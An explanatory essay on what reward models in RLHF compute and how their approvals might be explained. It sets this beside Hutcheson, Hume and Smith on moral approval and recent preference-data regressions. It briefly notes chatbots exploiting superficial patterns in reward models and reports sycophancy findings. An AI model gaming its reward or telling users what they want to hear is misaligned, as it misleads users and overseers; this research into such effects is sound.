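# Can a Reward Model's Approvals Be Explained by Simpler Drivers?

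## What does a reward model compute, and what would explain its approval?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Developers train it on people's comparisons of responses, so that the responses people preferred tend to score higher. They then use the scores to train another model, usually a chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because some goals are hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a good reply to someone who is panicking about a presentation, but most people can read two replies and say which they prefer.

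What the network has learned from those choices is a separate question. An *approval* is the network's disposition to score one response above another; the word implies no feeling. Some approvals may be explained by a simple feature, such as length, directness or the presence of a refusal. A *driver* is a simpler feature that someone proposes as the explanation of an approval. There may be other approvals that no proposed driver explains. Telling the two kinds apart requires knowing what the score is, how the network produces it, and what would count as explaining it.

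### How developers make and use one

The standard recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. In the first, which has little to do with rewards, developers fine-tune a language model on examples of questions with answers, about ten thousand in the early recipe, until it answers questions itself. Before this step, the model only continues text, so given a question about the capital of France, it may produce more questions about capitals.

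Next, the model writes several responses to each prompt and people rank them. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts, with four to nine responses to each. Each ranking is then split into *preference pairs*, which are two responses to the same prompt with a label for the preferred one, so nine responses make 36 pairs. Other developers show a worker two responses and ask for a choice. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) add in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that workers generally have detailed instructions about which styles or values to prioritize. Developers often reduce the data to "chosen" and "rejected" labels, which don't record how much better the chosen response was or why it was chosen. Meta included the size of the preference in training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because it had stopped helping much.

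Then developers build the network. They start from a language model, usually the one from the first step, which is the reward model's *base model*. Its last layer normally turns the network's internal state into a probability for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Developers replace that layer with a *reward head*, which turns the same internal state into one number. If *h* is the internal state after the last word of the response, a long list of numbers, the head computes

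r = w · h + b

where *w* is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the head and, in most designs, the network underneath it too, typically in a single pass through the data. Everything the base model had learnt about text is there at the start.

In the last step the chatbot in training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity it maximises is

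average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how large the penalty for drifting is. Developers need a penalty like this because the score is only a proxy for what they want. If they optimize the score too hard, they get responses that score well but are no better. Even with milder optimization, the chatbot produces more of whatever the reward model approves of, whether the reasons for that approval are good or bad.

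Reward models with similar training can differ in what they approve. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models by asking what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and having each model score every entry in its vocabulary as the answer. The rankings differed markedly, even between models from the same developer. The models were trained on whole replies rather than single words, so the size of the disagreement may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a model's approvals from a description of its training objective.

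By 2026, learned reward models are one of several methods used in post-training (everything done to a model after it has learnt to predict text). For mathematics and code, developers can often use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. Some developers also train separate specialist models and distil them into one, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) does with more than ten. Where no checker exists, as with tone or advice, the reward may come from a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, or from a generative reward model, which is a language model that produces a judgement as text. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a language model assessing rubric criteria one by one. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models. It reports that outcome reward models give a steady and efficient signal, but that a chatbot can more easily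 exploit them through superficial patterns. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative reward model for tasks without a checker, though this model is fitted to preference pairs with much the same loss as a single-number one. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) expresses the common view that preference-based reward models apply broadly but can be opaque.

### What the number means

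The link between scores and choices is a rule from 1952, the *Bradley-Terry model*, which statisticians first used for contests between players. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first response is the preferred one:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The model's predicted probability that a person would pick A over B is then 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), which is about 1 / 1.22, or 82 percent.

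Training uses the same formula. For each preference pair the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the person picked A, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, and training changes little. If the person picked B, to which the model gave only an 18 percent chance, the loss is about 1.70, and training pushes the two scores towards each other much more strongly. The network's training consists only of these adjustments, repeated over many thousands of pairs.

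If we add 10 to both scores, A has 12.0 and B has 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5 and the probability is still 0.82. The loss doesn't change either, so training doesn't favour the original scores over the new ones. The network could even add 10 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every response to another, because both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt. The score therefore has no natural zero. A score of −0.4 doesn't indicate disapproval, and a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a reward model on fresh pairs and on downstream results, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

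Under Bradley-Terry, the size of the gap between two scores affects the probability that the higher-scored response is preferred. Doubling both scores, to 4.0 and 1.0, raises that probability to 0.95. But picking the better response doesn't require knowing the size of the gap. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, so any rescaling that preserves the order will do.

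Explaining a reward model's approval means explaining why it scored one response differently from another. We can't properly explain why an answer got 2.0 without comparing it to an alternative that got a different score. A feature that both responses share to the same degree can't be the driver of that difference, even if it matters in other comparisons.

Using a single number also limits which preferences a reward model can represent. Suppose people prefer A to B for its tone, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A because it's short. No three scores can reproduce that cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limit. A reward model fitted to such choices will still rank the three or tie them. More generally, Lambert and colleagues cite agreement rates between people and reward models of roughly 60 to 75 percent. So an explanation of why people preferred a response may not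 explain why the reward model approves of it, or vice versa.

Individual reward model scores can look arbitrary. *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an Interconnects newsletter post from early 2024, uses a publicly available reward model to score a sentence as each word is added. "I love to walk" scores −0.385, and "I love to walk the dog" scores 2.305. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means a 94 percent preference for the longer version. The highest score, 2.377, goes to a fragment that ends mid-question. Incomplete responses are known to get erratic scores, so the example probably reveals more about fragments than about finished answers, but it does show how little one can learn from the scores alone.

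### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a developer notices that a reward model tends to score bulleted answers above prose. The explanation "it favours bullets" could mean different things, which need different evidence.

A *predictive reduction* shows that a few named features predict which response is preferred. The developer counts bullets in a thousand fresh pairs and finds that the response with more of them gets the higher score 80 percent of the time. Bullets could predict the score this well without affecting it. Perhaps the people who wrote in bullets also covered more of the question, and the coverage raises the score. To check, the developer breaks the sentences of the prose answers into lists, word for word, and the scores hardly move, so the bullets predict the score but barely affect it.

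A *causal reduction* shows that changing a named feature, and little else, changes the score as predicted. Suppose that this time the list version consistently scores 1.5 points above the prose original. By the arithmetic above, that is enough to turn an even preference into an 82 percent preference for the list. Yet bullet counts might predict almost nothing in the developer's collection of pairs, even though the score depends on them, because nearly every response there has about the same number of bullets and a feature that doesn't vary can't predict differences in score.

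An *explanation by origin* traces an approval to the data or the earlier model that produced it. Suppose the developer finds a batch of comparisons whose labellers were told to prefer well-organised answers, retrains the reward model without that batch, and sees that bulleted answers no longer get higher scores. The developer now knows where the approval came from, but not which feature the model learned to reward. The model may have learned to reward short sentences with one claim each, which happened to be bulleted in that batch. In that case, adding bullets to an ordinary answer doesn't change its score, and the number of bullets no longer predicts which answer scores higher once the pairs include rambling answers with bullets.

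A developer can also explain an approval causally without knowing its origin. Suppose bullet points accurately predict a reward model's approval, and removing them while changing nothing else lowers the score, but people chose the bulleted answer in exactly half of the training comparisons. The base model would be one place to look for the source of the preference. Lambert and colleagues list, among the field's unexamined presumptions, the idea that a reward model contains no preferences except those in the data developers collected for it.

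All three kinds of explanation come in degrees. Suppose the winner in the earlier pair, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, has bullets and would score 1.4 without them. The bullets then account for 0.6 of the 1.5-point gap, and the remaining 0.9 is still enough for a 71 percent preference. So the bullets affect this approval but don't fully explain it. Much of the disagreement over whether someone has "explained" a reward model concerns how large the unexplained part is.

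### The basic tools

The main tool for predictive reduction is regression on features. A researcher describes each response by a few measurements, such as word count, number of bullets, whether it refuses, and perhaps a directness rating from another model. The regression gives each feature a weight, and the sum of the weighted differences between two responses predicts which one the reward model scores higher. Training a reward model is itself a form of regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, so this method amounts to building a small reward model with readable inputs and counting how often it agrees with the original. It can't find a feature that the researcher left off the list. It also has trouble separating the effects of correlated features, such as length and bullets, which often increase together.

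Causal reduction uses *counterfactual rewrites*, which are copies of a response that add or remove one feature and keep the rest as close as possible to the original. To find features to edit, *RewardExplainer* (2026) prompts a language model to name behaviours that a small edit could add or remove. It instructs the language model to explain the reward model's preference, not to judge which response is better. The candidates may be real improvements, such as better reasoning, or shortcuts, such as needless length or a confident tone. Changing only one feature is hard. For example, turning a paragraph into bullets also changes its line breaks and usually its connecting words.

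Other tools work inside the network. The internal state *h* is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers often find that a property of the text corresponds roughly to a *linear direction* in this space. To get a direction for refusal, for example, they might average the states for many refusals, average the states for many compliant answers, and subtract. The reward head is a direction too, namely *w*, and the gap between two responses is

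r(A) − r(B) = w · (h(A) − h(B))

with the constant *b* cancelling out, just as the added 10 did. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, takes this direction as the axis for all its analyses and splits a score into the contributions that different parts of the network make along it. A researcher who only reads off where a state lies along a direction has a correlation. One who shifts the state along the direction and recomputes the score has an experiment, although on the network's internals and not on any text that a person could have written.

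A *sparse autoencoder* finds features without researchers having to specify them in advance. It is a second network that learns to represent an internal state (or a text embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a passage) with a few active features from a much larger learned set, and to rebuild the original from them. Because so few are active at once, many respond to something a person can recognise, and researchers name them by reading the texts that activate them most. The reward head is linear, so if the states come from just before it, each active feature adds a definite amount to the score. The names are guesses, though. The rebuilt state also never exactly matches the original, so the features leave some of the score unexplained.

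None of these tools is enough by itself to find an origin. To find one, researchers retrain the reward model with part of the data removed, or compare reward models trained on the same data from different base models.

### When nothing simpler turns up

Suppose a reward model scores a gentle correction of a user's mistake above a curt one. A researcher matches the two for length, format, accuracy and directness, but the gap in scores remains. Regression and rewrites of the responses also reveal no simpler driver. The researcher might then call this a *primitive approval*, meaning an approval with no simpler driver at the level of description in use. Some eighteenth-century philosophers similarly held that human moral approval rests on nothing simpler.

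The last words of that definition matter because two claims are easy to confuse. "No simpler driver in this vocabulary" is a testable claim about a particular list of features. It may be true of a list of ten features and false of the thousands that a sparse autoencoder provides. "No simpler driver at all" is a claim about every possible list, so no failed search can establish it.

Without the word "simpler", the second claim is plainly false, because every score has a complete explanation in the network's weights. Anyone with the file and enough time could write down each multiplication and addition that turns the text into a score. Such an explanation exists for a preference for bullets and for a preference for kindness, so it can't distinguish a reducible approval from a primitive one. It is also no simpler than what it explains, since it has billions of terms and would have to be redone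 for each new pair of responses.

So drivers have to be simpler than the approval they explain. There must be few enough of them to list, each must be identifiable without using the reward model's score, and the same ones must explain the scores of many pairs. The second condition rules out circular explanations, such as attributing the gentle correction's higher score to its "quality" when the only measure of quality is the score itself. If a search tests candidates that meet these conditions and still fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was.

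## Can human moral approval be reduced to something simpler?

Philosophers in eighteenth-century Britain asked whether the approval people usually feel when they hear of a generous act comes from something more familiar, with self-interest as the favourite candidate. Unlike a reward model's approval, approval in their sense is a feeling, a kind of pleasure at someone's conduct or character. Francis Hutcheson thought this feeling came from a separate moral sense. David Hume and Adam Smith accepted most of his case against self-interest as the explanation, then tried to explain the moral sense itself.

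### Hutcheson's separate sense

In *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), Hutcheson opposed moralists who held that we approve of other people's virtue because it adds in some small way to our own happiness. He argued that a fruitful field and a generous friend can both be useful to us, but we don't love the field the way we love the friend. If two men do us the same service, one because he is fond of us and the other for his own gain, we feel quite differently about them. A falling beam may injure us as badly as a neighbour's punch, yet we resent only the neighbour. He added that we admire kind people in distant countries and past ages, who can't do anything for us.

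If approval were a response to advantage, the same advantage should always produce the same approval. The field and the friend don't test this very well because they differ in so many other ways. The two men are a better test, since they do the same good and differ only in motive. Someone who explains approval by self-interest could reply that the man who acts from fondness is more likely to help again, but that doesn't explain why we approve of someone who died centuries ago.

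Hutcheson concluded that we perceive moral goodness through a *moral sense*. He used "sense" to mean a tendency of the mind to receive an idea from an object whether we will it or not. We can't decide to find treachery lovely, any more than we can decide to see grass as red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* lists several other internal senses he described, including a "publick" sense that makes us pleased at other people's happiness, and a sense of honour.

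Hutcheson explained more of moral approval than the phrase "moral sense" might suggest. He held that we approve above all of a calm desire for the happiness of others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014). We respond to that desire as we perceive it, so we also approve of a malicious person who seems kind, as the Online Library of Liberty's *Hutcheson and the Passions* points out. Perceived benevolence is therefore the driver that explains why we approve of one person and not another. But Hutcheson had no simpler explanation for why perceived benevolence pleases us. He attributed it to human nature, and early believers in a moral sense tended to credit divine providence with giving us that nature. This explains where the moral sense came from without breaking it into simpler parts.

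### Hume's case against self-love

Hume agreed that moral approval can't be reduced to self-interest, and he strengthened the argument. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he looked for cases in which private interest and the public good differ. We approve of an enemy's brave deed even when it hurts us. Hume also tells of an Athenian statesman who got a rival banished, then secretly followed him to offer money for his exile. The rival lamented having to leave a city where even enemies were so generous. We approve of the statesman's generosity too, although it happened two thousand years ago.

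Hume then considered cases where private and public interest coincide, and found that approval grows stronger. He called this kind of test an *experimentum crucis*, or crucial experiment. Self-interest therefore contributes to approval, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people still approve when their private interest is absent or even opposed to the public's.

Someone who explains moral approval by self-interest could say that we imagine ourselves in ancient Athens and feel what we would have gained there. Hume thought that an interest we know to be imaginary couldn't produce a real feeling. He acknowledged an apparent counterexample, which is that people at the edge of a precipice tremble even when they believe they are safe. He answered that this fear fades with habit, whereas practice in judging character makes our feelings more discerning.

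Smith's answer in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) is probably better. A man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth without imagining labour pains of his own. When we condole with someone who has lost an only son, we imagine being that person, and we grieve on their account. So imagination can play a large part in approval without making it selfish.

A related theory, about motives rather than approval, holds that every kindness is disguised self-love. Hume, in *Of Self-love*, an appendix to the second *Enquiry*, replied that self-love can't be the only basic desire, because the pleasures it seeks come from satisfying other desires. Eating gives pleasure because we were already hungry, and hunger is a desire for food, not for pleasure. Fame pleases only people with some vanity, and an enemy's punishment pleases only people who are angry. Once people know the pleasure, they can pursue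 it for its own sake, but the other desire had to come first. If we can want food or revenge for reasons other than the pleasure they bring, we can want someone else's happiness in the same way.

Hume also denied that the selfish theory is simpler. It assumes only one basic desire, but having fewer causes is no gain if each case needs a new and elaborate explanation of how that desire produces the feelings. One such case is a mother who ruins her health nursing her sick child, then dies of grief after the child dies. Hume blamed a "love of simplicity" for much false reasoning in philosophy.

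### Why Hume wanted fewer principles, and where he stopped

With self-interest ruled out, Hume could have stopped at a moral sense, as Hutcheson did, but his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) argues for going further. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* and the section after it, Hume first ruled out reason as the source of approval. However closely we examine a murder, he argued, we find motives, passions and thoughts, but we find the vice only when we notice our own feeling of disapproval. He concluded that approval is a particular kind of pleasure, and asked what produces it.

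Hume called it absurd to suppose that each kind of approval has its own instinct, with one for gratitude, another for keeping promises, and another for not reading other people's letters. Our duties are practically endless, and original instincts can't plausibly cover them all, because infants would then have to be born with a complete system of ethics. In nature, a few principles generally produce great variety. So we have to cut down the list of original impulses and look for more general principles that produce the rest.

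The argument doesn't establish how few principles there are; there could be one, five or a dozen. It also doesn't rule out a long list that people learn, since nobody has to be born with the rule about letters. Hume addressed that possibility separately, in reply to sceptics who claimed that politicians had invented all moral distinctions to make people governable. He agreed that education can strengthen moral feelings and even, in the case of superstitions, create new ones. But if people had no moral feelings already, he argued, the words "honourable" and "shameful" would have meant nothing to them, and politicians could not have taught them the distinctions.

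The general principle Hume proposed was *sympathy*, by which he meant the passing of feelings from one person to another, not pity. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a later section of the *Treatise*, he explains that we infer a feeling from someone's voice or gestures, and our idea of it becomes so lively that we begin to feel it ourselves. Seeing the causes of a feeling has the same effect. For example, watching assistants lay out bandages and heat the irons before surgery fills us with pity and terror.

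Hume used sympathy to explain moral approval, starting with justice, which he regarded as a human invention for the good of society. He argued that we approve of justice because it is useful. A means can please us only if its end does, so the good of society must please us, even in societies that have nothing to do with us. We have no personal stake in the happiness of strangers, so it can please us only by sympathy. He then extended the explanation to generosity, mercy and other qualities that do people good, on the principle that one shouldn't add causes when one is enough. He also extended it to qualities that mainly benefit their owner. For example, we esteem a stranger whose skill in business gets him out of great difficulties, although his success brings us nothing. Hume concluded that a quality can please an observer in four ways, by being useful to its owner, useful to others, immediately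 agreeable to its owner, or immediately agreeable to others.

Hume's reduction of moral approval is incomplete, and he didn't claim otherwise. Wit and an easy manner please people immediately, without any thought of usefulness. Hume wrote that some qualities of this sort please through "original principles of human nature, which cannot be accounted for". He thought such cases were minor, and held that whether actions tend to make people happy or unhappy settles all the main lines of duty.

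In a note to section V of the second *Enquiry*, Hume traces moral approval back to fellow-feeling and stops there. Usefulness pleases us because the happiness it leads to pleases us, and other people's happiness pleases us because we have some humanity, or fellow-feeling. Hume thought it needless to ask why we have fellow-feeling, because everyone can find it in himself, the examination of causes has to stop somewhere, and every science has some principles so general that we can't hope to find more general ones. He thought it unlikely that anyone could resolve fellow-feeling into something simpler, but he didn't rule it out. If it were possible, he wrote, it would belong to another subject, and in moral philosophy we can safely treat fellow-feeling as original.

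Hume claimed only that fellow-feeling is primitive at the level of description he was using, and his own books show how that level can shift. In the *Treatise*, he had tried to explain sympathy in terms of an inference and an idea that turns into a feeling. About a decade later, in the *Enquiry* (1751), he called something close to sympathy original and relied more on a sentiment of humanity. *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem* (Taylor, 2015) argues that relying on this sentiment let him make a stronger case for the useful virtues, above all justice.

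Hume's argument about endless duties and his note on fellow-feeling are compatible. There are too many approvals for each to be basic, but something has to be basic if the explanation is to end. One can accept both points and still disagree with Hume about where it should end, as Smith did.

### Smith's remainder

Smith thought Hutcheson invented the moral sense because he had ruled out self-interest and reason as the source of approval and could think of no other familiar faculty. Hutcheson accepted that we can't call the moral sense itself virtuous or vicious, just as we can't call the sense of sight black or white. Smith gave the example of a man who cheers at a cruel and undeserved execution. We would call this man depraved, not just say his moral faculties were strange, and we would detest him more than the tyrant who ordered the execution, who may at least have acted from fear or resentment.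 So people do pass moral judgement on approvals, which makes little sense if approving is like seeing.

A defender could say instead that approval is a distinct emotion, like resentment. Smith replied that anger is recognisable as anger whether it is directed at a man, a woman or a child. But approval of a tender act softens us, while approval of a heroic one elevates us, and he could find no resemblance between the two feelings. This objection relies on introspection, so it will not persuade readers who do sense something common to both.

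Smith's own account builds on the fact that we judge other people's approvals. We approve of a neighbour's approval when it agrees with ours. Smith asked why agreement of feeling, if it explains approval in that case, should not explain it in every other. Sympathy, for him, means imagining ourselves in another person's position and finding that we feel as that person does.

Smith derived approval from four sources. We sympathise with the motives of the person who acts, and we share the gratitude of those who benefit. We notice that the conduct follows the general rules by which those sympathies usually work. We also see the conduct as part of a system that promotes happiness, which gives it a beauty like that of a well-designed machine. Smith challenged his readers to take any case of approval, subtract what comes from these sources, and say precisely what remains. He would happily let anyone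 attribute this remainder, which he called the "overplus", to a moral sense. He added that nobody had ever produced a case of the moral sense working alone, as joy or fear sometimes does.

The challenge is fair but harder to carry out than it sounds, because nobody can measure how much of a feeling comes from shared gratitude and how much from the beauty of the system, so nobody can do the subtraction. A supporter of Hutcheson could also ask why agreement of feeling should please us. Smith's account depends on that pleasure, much as Hutcheson's depends on the pleasure we take in benevolence. But sympathy also explains much outside morals, so Smith doesn't have to posit a faculty just for moral approval.

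### Correcting the raw feeling

We sympathize more with friends than with strangers and more with compatriots than with foreigners. Yet, as Hume acknowledged, we esteem the same qualities equally in China and in England. If sympathy varies and esteem doesn't, it seems esteem must come from something else.

Hume answered that we correct for our position, as we do with eyesight. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces, but we don't say that it has become less beautiful. A diligent servant may stir more affection in us than Marcus Brutus does in a history book, but we don't rank the servant's character higher, because we know how we would feel if we stood as close to Brutus. When we judge character, we take up a *general point of view*, setting aside our own interests and sympathising with the people who deal with the person in question. We do this for a practical reason: if everyone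 judged only from his own position, people would constantly contradict one another and could hardly discuss character. Hume allowed for luck in a similar way. A generous man in a dungeon can't help anyone, but we esteem him as much as if he could.

The correction often fails to change what people feel. Hume wrote that experience teaches us to correct our sentiments, or at least our language where the sentiments are more stubborn. On his account, a person's stated judgement can therefore differ from their feeling. Sympathy alone explains the feeling, but explaining the judgement also requires a habit of considering things from a particular point of view.

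Smith's counterpart is the *impartial spectator*, an imagined bystander with no stake in the matter. Gratitude and resentment are proper when every such bystander would share them, and we judge our own conduct by trying to see it through other people's eyes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith thought people come to do this because they want the approval of those they care about, find that they can't please everyone, and so imagine a judge between themselves and the people they live with.

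Either correction would undermine the reduction if it assumed a moral standard. If we count a spectator as impartial because he judges *rightly*, we assume what we are trying to explain. Smith's account of wanting approval avoids this problem, at least as an explanation of where the habit comes from. Hume avoids it by asking only for a position that ordinary people can take up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord with observing that this isn't the position of an all-knowing ideal observer, whose judgments couldn't help explain how real people come to approve of anything.

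### Several foundations or one?

Psychologists have since asked how many basic principles there are. Jonathan Haidt holds that most moral judgements are intuitions caused by flashes of feeling, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards to defend them. He argues that evolution has prepared people to respond to suffering with compassion, to cheating with anger, to arrogance in subordinates with contempt and to impurity with disgust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves moral disapproval too close to ordinary dislike, since we don't think everything that angers us is wrong.

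Haidt and his colleagues developed the idea into *moral foundations theory*. Its best-known version has five basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Cultures build on them in different ways, but none of the five reduces to another. Hume's argument about duties calls for a short list like this, though he would probably have tried to make it shorter.

Kurt Gray and his colleagues try to reduce moral judgement to perceived harm with their *dyadic theory* (a dyad is a pair). The theory holds that people judge an act wrong when they see an agent intentionally harming a vulnerable victim, and that the more clearly the act fits this pattern, the worse it seems. On this theory, people who condemn disloyalty or impurity also see harm in them, perhaps to the group or to someone's soul. Since the judgement depends on perceived harm, two people can disagree about an act because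 they disagree about who gets hurt.

There is evidence for both theories. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality*, told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive but victimless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities tended to treat the acts as matters of convention or taste. Most other participants condemned them, and their emotional reactions predicted their moral judgements better than their ratings of harm did. That counts against harm as the only driver. But Gray and Keeney (2015), in *Impure or Just Weird?*, found that the impurity stories in such research were stranger and less severe than the harm stories. Those differences, rather than separate moral foundations, might explain why people respond differently to the two kinds of story.

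*The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (Gray, Schein and Ward, 2014) reported five experiments in which people saw victims in supposedly harmless wrongs, and in which thinking about such wrongs automatically brought harm to mind. Gray and his colleagues concluded that people don't invent the harm afterwards to justify their judgements. But if judging an act wrong makes people see a victim, then the perceived harm is partly an effect of the judgement and to that extent can't explain it, which is a problem for the dyadic theory. The theory also becomes circular if the only sign that people perceive harm is that they condemn the act. A proper test would measure perceived harm separately from condemnation, change it, and see whether the condemnation changes too.

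### When people can't say why

Studies of *moral dumbfounding* bear on this dispute because they seem to show people condemning an act while accepting that it harms nobody. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed undergraduates about an ordinary moral dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife, and about several stories that provoke a strong reaction but involve no obvious harm. In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, sleep together once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The interviewer argued against each reason a participant gave, for example by pointing out that there was no risk of pregnancy. Participants could usually defend their view of the stolen drug, but when discussing the siblings, many abandoned one reason after another, kept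 their judgement, and admitted that they couldn't explain it.

Even if we take this result at face value, the disapproval could have a simpler cause. People often can't report what causes their feelings. A participant who runs out of reasons may still be responding to a sense of danger, to disgust, or to a rule learnt in childhood.

Critics also doubt that the participants had run out of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Haidt didn't count "it's unnatural" as a reason, though many people would, rightly or wrongly. It also reports the philosopher Daniel Jacobson's objection that the siblings took an enormous emotional risk, even if nothing went wrong. One can condemn a drunk driver for taking a risk, even if he gets home safely.

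In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) checked whether participants believed the story. Participants tended not to accept that what the siblings did was harmless, and some also endorsed the view that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, they could no longer distinguish the remaining amount of dumbfounding from zero.

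McHugh and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, replied that agreeing with a reason when a researcher offers it doesn't show that the reason produced the judgement. When they excluded only participants who had both agreed with the reason and mentioned it in their own words, dumbfounding reappeared. In further experiments, few people applied the harm reason consistently in other situations.

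How common dumbfounding is therefore depends on how strictly one defines having a reason. Royzman and colleagues' finding still seriously weakens the story of Julie and Mark as an example of harmless wrongdoing, since it can't serve as one for readers who don't believe that what they did was harmless. The finding supports the dyadic theory less than it may seem to, because the participants who objected to breaking the norm gave a reason unrelated to harm.

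## How much approval do a few named features predict?

People may have a simple reason for a moral judgement, or for preferring one chatbot response to another, even when they can't explain their choice. Researchers can use regression to look for that reason without asking people to explain themselves. If a short list of features predicts people's choices about as well as a reward model does, that supports a predictive reduction, at least of the choices the reward model learned from.

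### Early regressions

In an early study of length, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models for three public datasets of helpfulness comparisons tended to give longer responses higher scores. They also trained chatbots with a reward based only on length, which reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF in those settings. Some newer reward models favor shorter responses, so these results don't apply to all later models.

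Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested a longer list of features in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which investigates why chatbots tell users what they want to hear and whether human comparisons encourage it. They took pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people compared an assistant's replies. For each pair, the language model GPT-4 judged which reply was more truthful, more authoritative, more empathetic, closer to the user's own beliefs, and so on for about two dozen features. A regression on these judgements correctly predicted people's choices in about 71 percent of held-out pairs, which were not used to fit it. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data,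 got about 72 percent right.

A couple of dozen ratings predicted people's choices almost as well as a very large network did, but this doesn't show that the network used those features. Two predictors that are right 71 and 72 percent of the time could disagree on as many as 57 percent of pairs if they never made the same mistake. Some of the features also aren't very simple, since deciding which reply is more truthful takes a lot of knowledge. And GPT-4 had learned from human preferences, so its ratings may include some of the approval they are meant to explain.

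### Letting the data suggest the features

A regression can only use the features it is given. Movva, Milli and colleagues derive these features from the data, instead of choosing them in advance, in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (ICLR 2026; preprint October 2025).

An embedding model first turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each pair, subtracting the list for response B from the list for response A captures how the two responses differ, but a person can't tell from the resulting numbers what the differences are.

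To make these differences readable, Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on them. It describes each pair of responses with 32 features, of which about four are active on average. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does. Sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's internal activations often need tens of thousands of features, but they find that 32 are enough here. Using 128 didn't improve predictions of people's choices, although on one dataset it raised the number of distinct, describable features from 24 to 72.

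To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and describes how the two responses differ, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, a second language model reads it along with 300 other pairs and says which response in each pair fits it better, or that neither does. The correlation between those answers and the feature's real values is the description's *fidelity*. Movva and colleagues keep a feature only if this correlation is statistically significant after a strict correction for testing many features. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass. The average correlation is 0.33, so the names describe the features only loosely, and each feature responds to things that its name leaves out.

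Finally, they run a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

Here σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model, and α, β and γ are estimated from the data. Including word count keeps an effect of length from being attributed to a feature such as "gives several examples". Movva and colleagues then convert β into a change in win rate, which is the change in a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival and both are the same length.

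They leave out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, because correctness may decide those comparisons and text embeddings probably don't encode it. So the results apply to conversations where people can reasonably differ.

### How much the features predict

Movva and colleagues predict people's choices from all the features together and compare the results with those of a reward model they fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter language model. An 8-billion-parameter version did no better. They score the predictions by AUC (area under the curve), which is how often a predictor gives response A a higher chance of winning in a random pair where people preferred A than in a random pair where they preferred B. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

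The features average 0.672 and the reward model averages 0.766, over five datasets. Besides HH-RLHF, these are:

- LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers
- PRISM, whose annotators discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion
- Community Alignment, where annotators chose among four responses in conversations about values
- a set of Reddit comments, where the preferred comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other

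| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, full embeddings | AUC, reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

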